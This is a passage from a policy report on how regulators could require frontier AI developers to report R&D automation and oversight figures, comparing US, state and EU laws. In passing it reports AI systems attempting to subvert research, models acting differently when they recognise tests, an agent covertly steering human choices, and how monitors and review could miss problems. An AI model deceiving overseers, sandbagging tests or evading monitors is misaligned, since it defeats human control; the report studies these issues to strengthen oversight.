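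Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one, so a quarterly summary filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The section on transparency and reporting bans knowingly inaccurate statements only in the public report that accompanies a new model. California's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader. A developer that lied in a confidential federal summary might still be prosecuted under the general statute on false statements to the government, but prosecutors would have to prove that it lied knowingly and wilfully.

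### What Congress has done since July

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The 269-page June draft had been split into 11 bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that those assigned to the Science Committee had cleared it in the summer. None of the 11 had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought that a combined bill might get a vote in December.

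Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. The new version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also require disclosures about, and audits of, recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI systems to build their own successors largely without people. Disclosing defined figures would be very close to a metric report on AI R&D automation, but another summary would be much less useful to a regulator. Trahan released an outline on 19 November, but had not published the full text by the end of the month.

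Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

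Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a narrower reporting requirement. Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes his draft bill, which would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department of dangerous model capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have to alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours. Reporting dangerous capabilities is useful because developers can do it before any harm occurs. But the draft would not create a regular series of data, and it had no penalties when Collab365 described it.

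ARI's blueprint is the only detailed plan here that would make defined figures the core of what companies file, but Congress would first have to turn it into a bill. The House bill of August 2026 on self-improving AI is further along and lists some of the right metrics, but its testing programme is voluntary.

### What preemption would do to state duties

Preemption means federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from imposing stricter rules, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. California's power to collect figures from AI developers may depend on which one Congress chooses.

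The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower. Section 9(b), quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says in its summary that the clause matches preemption to the functions the federal act would take over.

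Those functions include nearly everything a state metric report would do. Under that clause, California could hardly adopt its agency's recommendation on automation levels, because a duty to report those levels would be a new risk-transparency obligation. The state would lose the power to require figures, and the federal act would not require them either.

Trahan's November outline would make the federal rules a minimum for state laws instead of a maximum. More protective state laws would remain in force, so California could add automation levels to its summaries. But it isn't always obvious which law is more protective. California's ban on misleading statements is broader than the July bill's, but its definition of an incident is narrower. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and only the second approach would reliably preserve the stronger part of each.

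States would keep some powers even if federal law limited what they could require. The July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the quarterly summaries and incident reports, and sue for penalties themselves. Under SB 53, if the Office of Emergency Services finds that federal incident rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's, a developer can meet the state's incident duty by following the federal rules. This option would not remove the duty to file quarterly summaries, because that duty is in a different section of SB 53.

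The industry's argument for one national rule is strong when applied to reported figures. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at a December panel that states could define AI products differently (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If five states each defined "human review" differently, developers would have more work and regulators would have fewer comparable figures. The association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much less persuasive because it rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

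Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The rapid change in Anthropic's automation figures supports his point. A metric that Congress chose in 2027 might be useless by 2029, and a federal ceiling on state reporting requirements would stop any state from trying a better one. Congress could avoid both problems by setting common definitions for the figures that every developer must file, while leaving states free to require more.

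The administration has also tried to restrain the states without a statute, after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some of those laws as preempted. Neither action can repeal SB 53, but political pressure can still stop a bill before it becomes law. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required incident reports within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

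### The main instruments compared

The status column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who files, and with whom | What and when | Maximum penalty | Figures or narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers send summaries, and all frontier developers report incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use risk every three months; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Narrative |
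| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers, with the state | Incidents within 72 hours; published safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mainly narrative |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, with the AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days; model reports at release, with updates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Both, but the figures describe models |
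| US proposed rule of 2024 | Abandoned | Developers above 10^26 operations and owners of large clusters, with the Commerce Department | Quarterly notice, then answers within 30 days | $10,000 or a year in prison, or both | Answers to the department's questions |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee, under revision | Three tiers of developer, with the Commerce Department | Internal-use risk every three months from large developers; incidents within 72 hours from all | $1 million per violation per day | Narrative |
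| Moran's draft | Draft | AI developers, with the Commerce Department | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents within seven days | None specified | Narrative |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal by an advocacy group | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs, with a federal regulator | Quarterly report; significant changes within four business days | For Congress to set | Figures, with estimates as a supplement |

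## Choosing which metrics to require

Two papers published in 2026 together propose 21 measures of AI development, and developers have begun to publish several of their own. A form covering all of them would be expensive to complete and hard to read, so a regulator needs a short list, with a reason for including each measure.

### Six tests for a metric

A figure belongs on the form if it passes most of these tests and fails none of them badly.

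1. It bears on a specific risk. If the figure moved sharply, an informed official would think some particular harm more or less likely.
2. It has a clear definition, so that two people working from the same records get the same number.
3. An outsider can audit it by recomputing it from logs.
4. It means the same thing at every company.
5. It is hard to distort. The cheapest way to improve the figure should be to improve the practice behind it.
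6. It is affordable to collect, given what it reveals.

The tests often conflict. OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its own research, that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to interpret. It thinks the success rate of its agents could be more useful, but finds that metric complex to develop and validate.

Measures of volume do worst on the risk test. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. About 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. A run like that makes any ratio of AI output to human output enormous, but a regulator can't tell from the ratio whether people were in control.

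### The 14 metrics of March 2026

Chan and colleagues wrote the most systematic list of metrics. They rate each one for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the result would be, and recommend some to companies, governments or third parties such as non-profit research groups.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Recommended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low | Companies |
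| 2. AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies |
| 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Nobody in particular |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Nobody in particular |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Nobody in particular |
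| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Companies; third parties to design surveys |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Companies and governments; third parties to design surveys |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies; third parties to build the software |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies |
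| 10. Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies and governments |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies; third parties to estimate |
| 12. How compute is divided among activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies and governments; third parties to estimate |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Companies and governments |
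| 14. Actions AI systems may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies |

The four metrics Chan and colleagues recommend to governments all reveal something a company would rather not publish. It is sensible for governments to collect these, since companies already publish favourable benchmark scores. But Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the figures confidentially as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates would help officials follow the industry's progress but could not show which developer to investigate, so a regulator that wants to use the reports to open investigations needs each company's figures separately.

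Two of the four metrics also do poorly on the tests. The metric on high-stakes decisions depends on researchers' opinions of how much an AI system contributed, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate its contribution to protect their reputations. Counts of subversion attempts depend on how hard a company looks for them, so a developer that installed a better monitor would probably report more attempts, and one with a poor monitor might report none.

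Human review share, the figure that started the inquiry at Northmoor, is not one of the 14. A regulator could calculate it from the review records a company would keep for metric 9. To make this possible, the company would have to label which parts of its work AI wrote, even though people and AI systems often write parts of the same file.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their metrics. Many are lagging indicators, so by the time a figure looks alarming there may be much less time to act. Companies collect most of the data themselves and could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Progress also does not rise in proportion to automation. If people still do one essential task, such as setting research direction, progress may remain slow even when the metrics show very high automation. Automating that last task could then speed up research dramatically while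 barely changing the metrics.

### Training

Compute is the easiest metric on the list to audit. Developers track it closely to control costs, and a large training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. The main difficulty is sorting it into categories, because companies organise their research differently.

Total compute can also conceal an important change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the compute allocated to models of that class for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. On those figures, total compute for this work fell by only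 about 2%, so a regulator who saw only the total would have missed the effect of this safety decision. The form should therefore divide compute by class of model and by activity, including training, evaluation and the internal use of agents.

The date a developer starts a training run above a set size is an even simpler metric. It gives regulators notice of a model before the model exists, and they can confirm the date with cluster records. A company could try to stay below that size by splitting one run into several, so the definition should count all the compute that goes into a model, including later training.

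Compute's share of research spending looks attractive because accountants already have the numbers. Chan and colleagues define it as

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100.

Suppose Northmoor spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, a capital share of 75%. If the price of compute rises by a third and nothing else changes, Northmoor spends $8 billion of its $10 billion total on compute and the share becomes 80%, although its AI systems do no more of the work than before. The capital share easily passes the audit test, but it is too weak an indicator of risk to include on a short form.

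### Evaluation

Test results are directly relevant to how dangerous a model is, but they are poor for tracking change over time. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had already reached the ceiling of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Test questions also leak into training data, and scores depend on the tools an agent gets. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

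Even a shared test doesn't guarantee comparable results. OpenAI tracks its progress with an internal version of the Epoch AI index that METR also used at Anthropic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's November figures, says scores on OpenAI's version have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures use different versions of the index and different starting dates, so they do not show that OpenAI is moving faster than the rest of the industry.

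A regulator can use test results if the company also reports the test version, the tools allowed and the highest possible score, but the timing of the tests would make a better standard metric. If Northmoor's researchers start using a new model for real work on 3 March and the company finishes its dangerous-capability tests on 24 March, it has used the model for 21 days before finishing the tests. The regulator could confirm both dates from access logs and test records.

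Regulators need to define this figure carefully. Internal use should count as starting when anyone outside the testing team can run the model on real work. Developers save many copies of a model during training, so a company could test an early copy, keep training, and claim that it tested the model before using it. Companies should therefore report which copy they tested and how much training followed. They will still choose different tests, so a short gap shows that a company tested promptly but doesn't show that its tests were any good.

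### Oversight

At Northmoor, people reviewed a share of the code changes that AI wrote. AI agents also take many actions that never become a code change, and automated monitors check most of these.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one monitor at Anthropic checks every agent action on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than 1 billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another monitor examines transcripts of agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

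Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues infer it from the flag rate, which is one to two transcripts in every thousand. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also gives this rate.

| Step | If the monitor flags 2 in 1,000 | If it flags 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged each week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
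| Implied total | 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million | 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million |
| Transcripts people review each week | 50 | 50 |
| Share people review | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 0.00005%, or one in two million |

The arithmetic is right, but the three inputs are weak because they are round numbers and cover only one platform. The calculation also assumes that the weekly count and the flag rate refer to the same flags. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, presents the rate separately and describes it as a share of agent activity, which might not mean whole transcripts.

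We can roughly check this against Anthropic's other figures. About 30,000 agents were working on the platform at any one time. If they produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, the average transcript would cover only three to six minutes of one agent's work. With about 1 billion decisions in the month, each transcript would contain roughly two to five decisions. Transcripts could be this short if agents hand many small jobs to other agents, but we would also expect this result if the flag rate and the weekly count used different units.

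Even if the true total were a hundred times smaller, people would review no more than 0.01% of transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues use that safer limit in their summary. But the 50 reviews are only the last stage of safety monitoring, and they don't include staff reading an agent's work while doing their own. The system also selects the highest-priority cases, so if the monitors choose well, 50 transcripts could reveal more than 50,000 random ones.

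Pistillo and colleagues also infer from an OpenAI report of March 2026 that the company escalated 0.001–0.01% of its agents' coding sessions for review. That is at least ten times the estimate for Anthropic, but a coding session may be much longer than one of Anthropic's transcripts, so we can't tell which company's staff review more. A form could solve much of this by asking how many transcripts there were, how many the monitors flagged, how many a person read, and how many hours of agent work they covered. The companies would still need to define a transcript the same way.

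### Planted flaws and time to fix

Review counts measure effort, but a regulator also needs to know how much the reviewers miss. In its November paper, Apollo proposes that developers plant harmless test flaws in agents' work and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If Northmoor planted 200 flaws and 30 got past both, its miss rate would be 15%.

Other industries already run tests in which the tester knows the right answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite US airport security, where the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose contents the testers know. Apollo has run similar exercises against automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged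 that it did not extensively evaluate the human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

The miss rate does better on the risk test than any other oversight figure. It is hard to compare between companies, though, because a company that planted obvious flaws would report a low rate. Reviewers who suspect a check may also be more alert than usual, which would make their everyday detection look better than it is. A regulator or an independent body could supply the flaws and vary their difficulty, but that would cost more than counting log entries, and publishing a description of the flaws would invalidate the check.

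Apollo also proposes measuring how long people take to review and fix a problem. The total time has three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In OpenAI's September incident, stopping the run took far longer than noticing the problem, so faster monitoring would have saved very little time. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, or within a few days early in a model's deployment. That figure doesn't include the time needed to fix a problem.

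These intervals come from timestamps, so they are easy to collect and can be audited. They also show when reviewers are falling behind. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up reviews in an emergency, but they doubt that this would be enough.

A developer could shorten the average time to close a flag without making anything safer, by letting AI systems close most flags within seconds while people reviewed fewer cases. Apollo would therefore have companies report flags closed by AI separately. Companies should also report the median time, the slowest cases, and the number of cases still open, because unresolved cases have no completion time.

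### How far AI does the research

Epoch AI has published a taxonomy that divides AI research tasks into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It rates the automation of each task on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. At AL5, as Mint describes it, an AI system would find a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

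Anthropic applied the scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced its R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level.

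The 26% of work that Claude "leads" is the work rated AL4. More than 90% is rated AL3 or above, and none is rated AL5. Business Today reports that Anthropic warns of the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A regulator would need people to rate a sample of the same tasks, and would have to set a weight for each category. If all 378 categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, but weighting by staff hours or computing power could give a very different share from the same ratings.

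A list of tasks also goes out of date. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes what work a company does. If agents run experiments that staff would once have skipped, AI's share rises even though people are still doing everything they did before. The regulator could reduce the problem by asking for the number of tasks in each category as well as the percentage.

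OpenAI reports different metrics. In September, it estimated that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every human workday. The figure later rose to 5.7. The company also used Epoch's taxonomy to sort the tokens its agents produced and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of them. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because a decision to cancel a project takes fewer words than the code for one experiment.

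OpenAI's *Research acceleration* post of November put more weight on success rates. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI wants a law requiring AI companies to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, but its two posts show that such a law would have to define in detail what companies measure.

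| | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest headline | 26% of AI R&D work in August 2026 | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026 |
| What the percentage is a share of | The company's AI R&D work | Tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| What counts | AI does most of the task and people supervise | The agent completes the task |
| Who judges | Claude | An automated classifier, in the September method |
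| What it leaves out | How often the work was right | Work that researchers never gave to an agent |

One company's agents can have a lower success rate than another's and still do a larger share of its research. Suppose two companies each have 100 research tasks. The first gives its agents the 30 easiest, and they complete 27, a success rate of 90%. The second gives its agents all 100, and they complete 46. The second company's success rate is only 46%, but its agents complete 46% of all its tasks, compared with 27% at the first.

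OpenAI's figures are also difficult to compare over time. The September post reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, while the November headline refers to tasks that agents completed on their own. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If staff gave better agents harder work, the success rate could stay flat while automation rose. The September analysis also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

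The definition of safety work can easily change when people report how much compute it uses. Mint reports that in the week of 13–20 July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI R&D compute to safety work, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI systems carried out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the 6–12% as going to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. Anthropic considers its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. OpenAI measures staff time instead, and recorded 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January. A regulator can't combine a share of one week's compute with the growth in staff time. To require either figure, it would have to define safety work and ask for data from a whole quarter, so that a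 company couldn't choose a good week.

### A fully automated line inside a modest average

Pistillo and colleagues point out that company-wide averages can also hide a line of research in which AI systems already lead every step, if people remain involved in most of the company's work.

Suppose a developer has ten lines of research, each with five tasks: choosing the question, designing the experiment, writing the code, running it and analysing the result. AI leads only the coding in nine of the lines, but leads all five tasks in the tenth.

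| | AI-led tasks | All tasks | Share AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine lines with one AI-led task each | 9 | 45 | 20% |
| One line with five AI-led tasks | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Whole company | 14 | 50 | 28% |

Another company could also report 28% if AI led two tasks in each of four lines and one task in each of the other six. People would then lead at least three tasks in every line.

The average is also a poor warning of change. When people still chose the question in the tenth line, the first company's share was 13 out of 50, or 26%. (The match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence.) Handing that choice to AI removed the last task that people led, but raised the share by only two percentage points. Chan and colleagues describe this problem, in which automating the final bottleneck barely changes the metrics.

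At AL4, people still approve the results of an AI-led line, but nobody in the tenth line does any of the steps, so approval is the only human check left. Apollo therefore wants automation levels for each category of task and a flag on every line in which AI leads all the tasks. A company could avoid the flag by merging such a line with another on paper. The regulator could make this harder by defining a line as work that shares a goal and a budget, and by requiring the developer to explain any merger.

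### What agents may spend and decide

Automation levels describe how people and AI divide the work. Two of Apollo's other measures concern what agents can do without asking.

One metric is how much compute agents may allocate to experiments without a person's approval, along with their access to training runs and evaluations. An agent that can start its own training experiments could affect the next model, while one that can only make existing code run faster can do limited harm. Apollo counts agents together if they can coordinate, which makes a large difference to the result. If each of 1,000 agents may spend $500 without approval, the group can spend $500,000.

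The limit on the amount of compute that agents may use without approval is one of the easiest measures of autonomy to audit, because both the limit and actual use leave records. Like the permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose, the written limit may differ from practice, since staff grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. The developer should therefore report both the limit and how much compute the agents actually used without approval.

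The other measure is a list of decisions that the company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions but hasn't specified which. Epoch's taxonomy doesn't settle which decisions to reserve, since it includes choices such as which experiment to run next but not whether to relax monitoring. The list isn't a number, but once a company has reserved a decision, it can report how many times an AI agent made that decision anyway.

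People might still approve decisions without scrutinizing them. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of people's choices were for the option their AI agent was secretly promoting, though that figure alone doesn't show how many would have chosen it without the agent. Apollo would test approval by planting flawed proposals and recording how often people reject them. But reserved decisions are rare, so a quarterly percentage might be based on two or three cases, and a regulator would do better to ask for the individual results.

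### A short candidate list

The grades below are rough, and assume that the regulator supplies the definitions discussed above.

| Candidate | Risk | Definition | Audit | Comparison | Hard to distort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by model class and activity, with start dates of large runs | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Days of internal use before dangerous-capability tests finish | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
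| Agent transcripts: total, flagged and read by people | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Time from an agent's action to flag, review and fix | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Compute that agents may use, and did use, without approval | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Reserved decisions, and the number that AI agents made anyway | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
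| Share of planted flaws that monitors and people miss | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Automation level by task category, with wholly AI-led lines | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |

A regulator could require the first six metrics from the start, though none does well on every test. Most measure either how quickly oversight happens or how much freedom agents have, and a company could score well on all six while its reviewers missed serious problems.

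The planted-flaw test therefore deserves a trial despite its cost. Two or three developers could start with a common set of flaws from an independent body, and the regulator could extend the requirement once it knew how much scores varied with the difficulty of the flaws. Automation levels come closest to showing when people have stopped directing research, but they also need a trial because they depend on judgement. The only published company-wide figures come from a developer that used its own model to rate them. Outside human raters should first check whether they reach the same levels from the same records.

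Regulators should leave code share, agent-workdays and staff estimates of productivity off the form. Companies can continue to publish them, and officials can read the published figures.

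## Writing the form and checking what is filed

Before developers can report the chosen metrics, the rules must specify who files, what counts toward each figure and which records a company must keep. A loose rule on any of these points would let a company improve its figures without improving its practices.

### Who files, and for which models

A frontier developer often belongs to a group of companies, and a sister company may own the chips or employ some of the researchers. If only the company that trains the model has to report, that company can move its agents' experiments to an affiliate and leave them out of its report.

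The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act only partly prevents this. It counts affiliates' revenue and spending when assigning a developer to a tier, but it doesn't explicitly require the quarterly summary to cover affiliates' work. It also defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Adding "directly or" before that phrase would fix the definition.

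A safer rule would require the parent to file one report for the whole group and to name every affiliate or contractor that ran the developer's models or supplied computing power for its research. Payments to contractors would appear in the accounts, but an independent partner that ran experiments in exchange for access to the results might not send an invoice. The regulator would have no reliable way to find that work unless somebody disclosed it.

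The rules must also specify which models developers have to report on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released. A system might qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or reasons in a form that people can't read. Under the guide, a company that uses several similar models needs to report only on the riskiest one and explain why the report's argument also applies to the others.

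By contrast, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the task. It includes any model that does work such as AI research, model evaluation or producing training data, even if the public can also use it. This definition suits a metric report better because, under the IAPS test, the hypothetical developer Northmoor could run its research agents on a model it also sells, and the figures would then omit their work.

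A metric can change depending on which models it covers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

### Units and definitions

OpenAI's figures for agent use show how much the choice of unit can matter. In September it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). It later reported 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If both descriptions are exact and researchers work five days a week, the later figure is equivalent to 5.7 × 7 ÷ 5, or about 8, per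 human workday, and the increase is much larger than the published numbers suggest.

Money is also a poor unit. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices for outside customers. If OpenAI halved its prices, the figure would halve even though the agents did the same work. A form should ask for physical quantities such as chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and for the type of chip.

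Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report what share of their internal inference (running finished models) goes to models that do sensitive internal work. They would let developers measure that share in operations, chip-hours or tokens. But a large model uses more computing power per token than a small one, so the same models could account for 20% of a company's tokens and 60% of its chip-hours. The regulator should choose one unit for each line of the form.

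Companies' figures may not be comparable even when they use the same unit. OpenAI has proposed that developers share their models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi supports the idea but points out that scores depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens. A regulator could reduce the effect of these token differences by giving every company the same text and asking for the score per character, but a company whose training data resembled that text would still have an advantage.

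A task is the hardest unit to define. Delaney and colleagues note that there is no simple way to count and weight software tasks, or to decide how much human review stops a task from counting as autonomous. Suppose AI leads 40 of Northmoor's 100 research tasks. If Northmoor splits each of the 60 tasks that people lead into three, AI leads 40 of 220 tasks, and AI's share falls from 40% to 18% even though the work is the same.

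The regulator should write the definition itself, as well as asking for task counts and, when the definition changes, for figures under both the old and new versions. Examiners could also classify the same sample of old tasks every year to see whether the company's standards have drifted. These measures work well against relabelling but less well when the research itself changes, because last year's tasks may no longer exist.

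### Period and deadline

Internal use can grow quickly within a quarter. OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August, and the October figure was about four times as high. A quarterly average would hide most of that rise. Charnock and colleagues would use the average for the month before publication, which is more current but easier to manipulate.

Suppose Northmoor's agents use 90 million chip-hours in July, 90 million in August and 30 million in September. If the form covers only September, Northmoor reports 30 million, less than half its monthly average of 70 million for the quarter. Northmoor could deliberately lower the reported figure by scheduling its largest experiments early in the quarter.

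The form should therefore require totals for all three months and for the busiest week. It should count computing power on the day the chips ran, so that a run lasting from September to October appears in both quarters. Every day then falls in some report, so a company can't hide a run by choosing its dates. It can still delay reporting a run by starting it just after the quarter ends, so large changes need a separate, faster filing.

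A short deadline produces fresher figures but more mistakes. Large listed US companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their accounts, and a similar period should be enough for counts that come from logs. Companies should have more time for the first report, because Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to make an inventory of its internal models and set up a reporting process.

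### Signatures, records and corrections

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to name three contacts, one of whom receives the government's questions, but it does not require anyone to sign the quarterly summary. It does require the lead assessor at an independent verification organization (IVO) to certify that the IVO's report is accurate and omits nothing material. A metric report needs a similar certificate from an executive who controls both the research and its records. The certificate should list any system the figures do not cover.

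The bill's record-keeping rule also works poorly for internal models. A developer must keep its audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others, so it is unclear how long a company that keeps all its models in-house must keep the report. Counting the retention period from the filing date would be clearer. The regulator could require companies to keep the records behind each figure for five years, but let them delete most full agent transcripts sooner if they keep a random sample.

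Companies can also avoid reporting a bad figure by no longer measuring it, a problem familiar from the under-reporting of workplace injuries. The law can treat a blank line for a required metric as a failure to file. Delaney and colleagues would have companies explain every omission, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an omission was deliberate.

There is no adequate solution for measurements that companies can choose not to make. A regulator could ask a company to give notice when it stops taking a measurement it has previously reported, but can't make the company design a new test that might embarrass it.

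The rules should also make it easy to correct a mistake. The FRONTIER Act provides for amendments to incident reports but doesn't mention amending a quarterly summary. A correction should show the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change, and restate earlier quarters if the same error affected them. The regulator should keep the original, because if a company's corrections always show less oversight than it first reported, the errors may not be accidental.

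### ARI's quarterly and four-day filings

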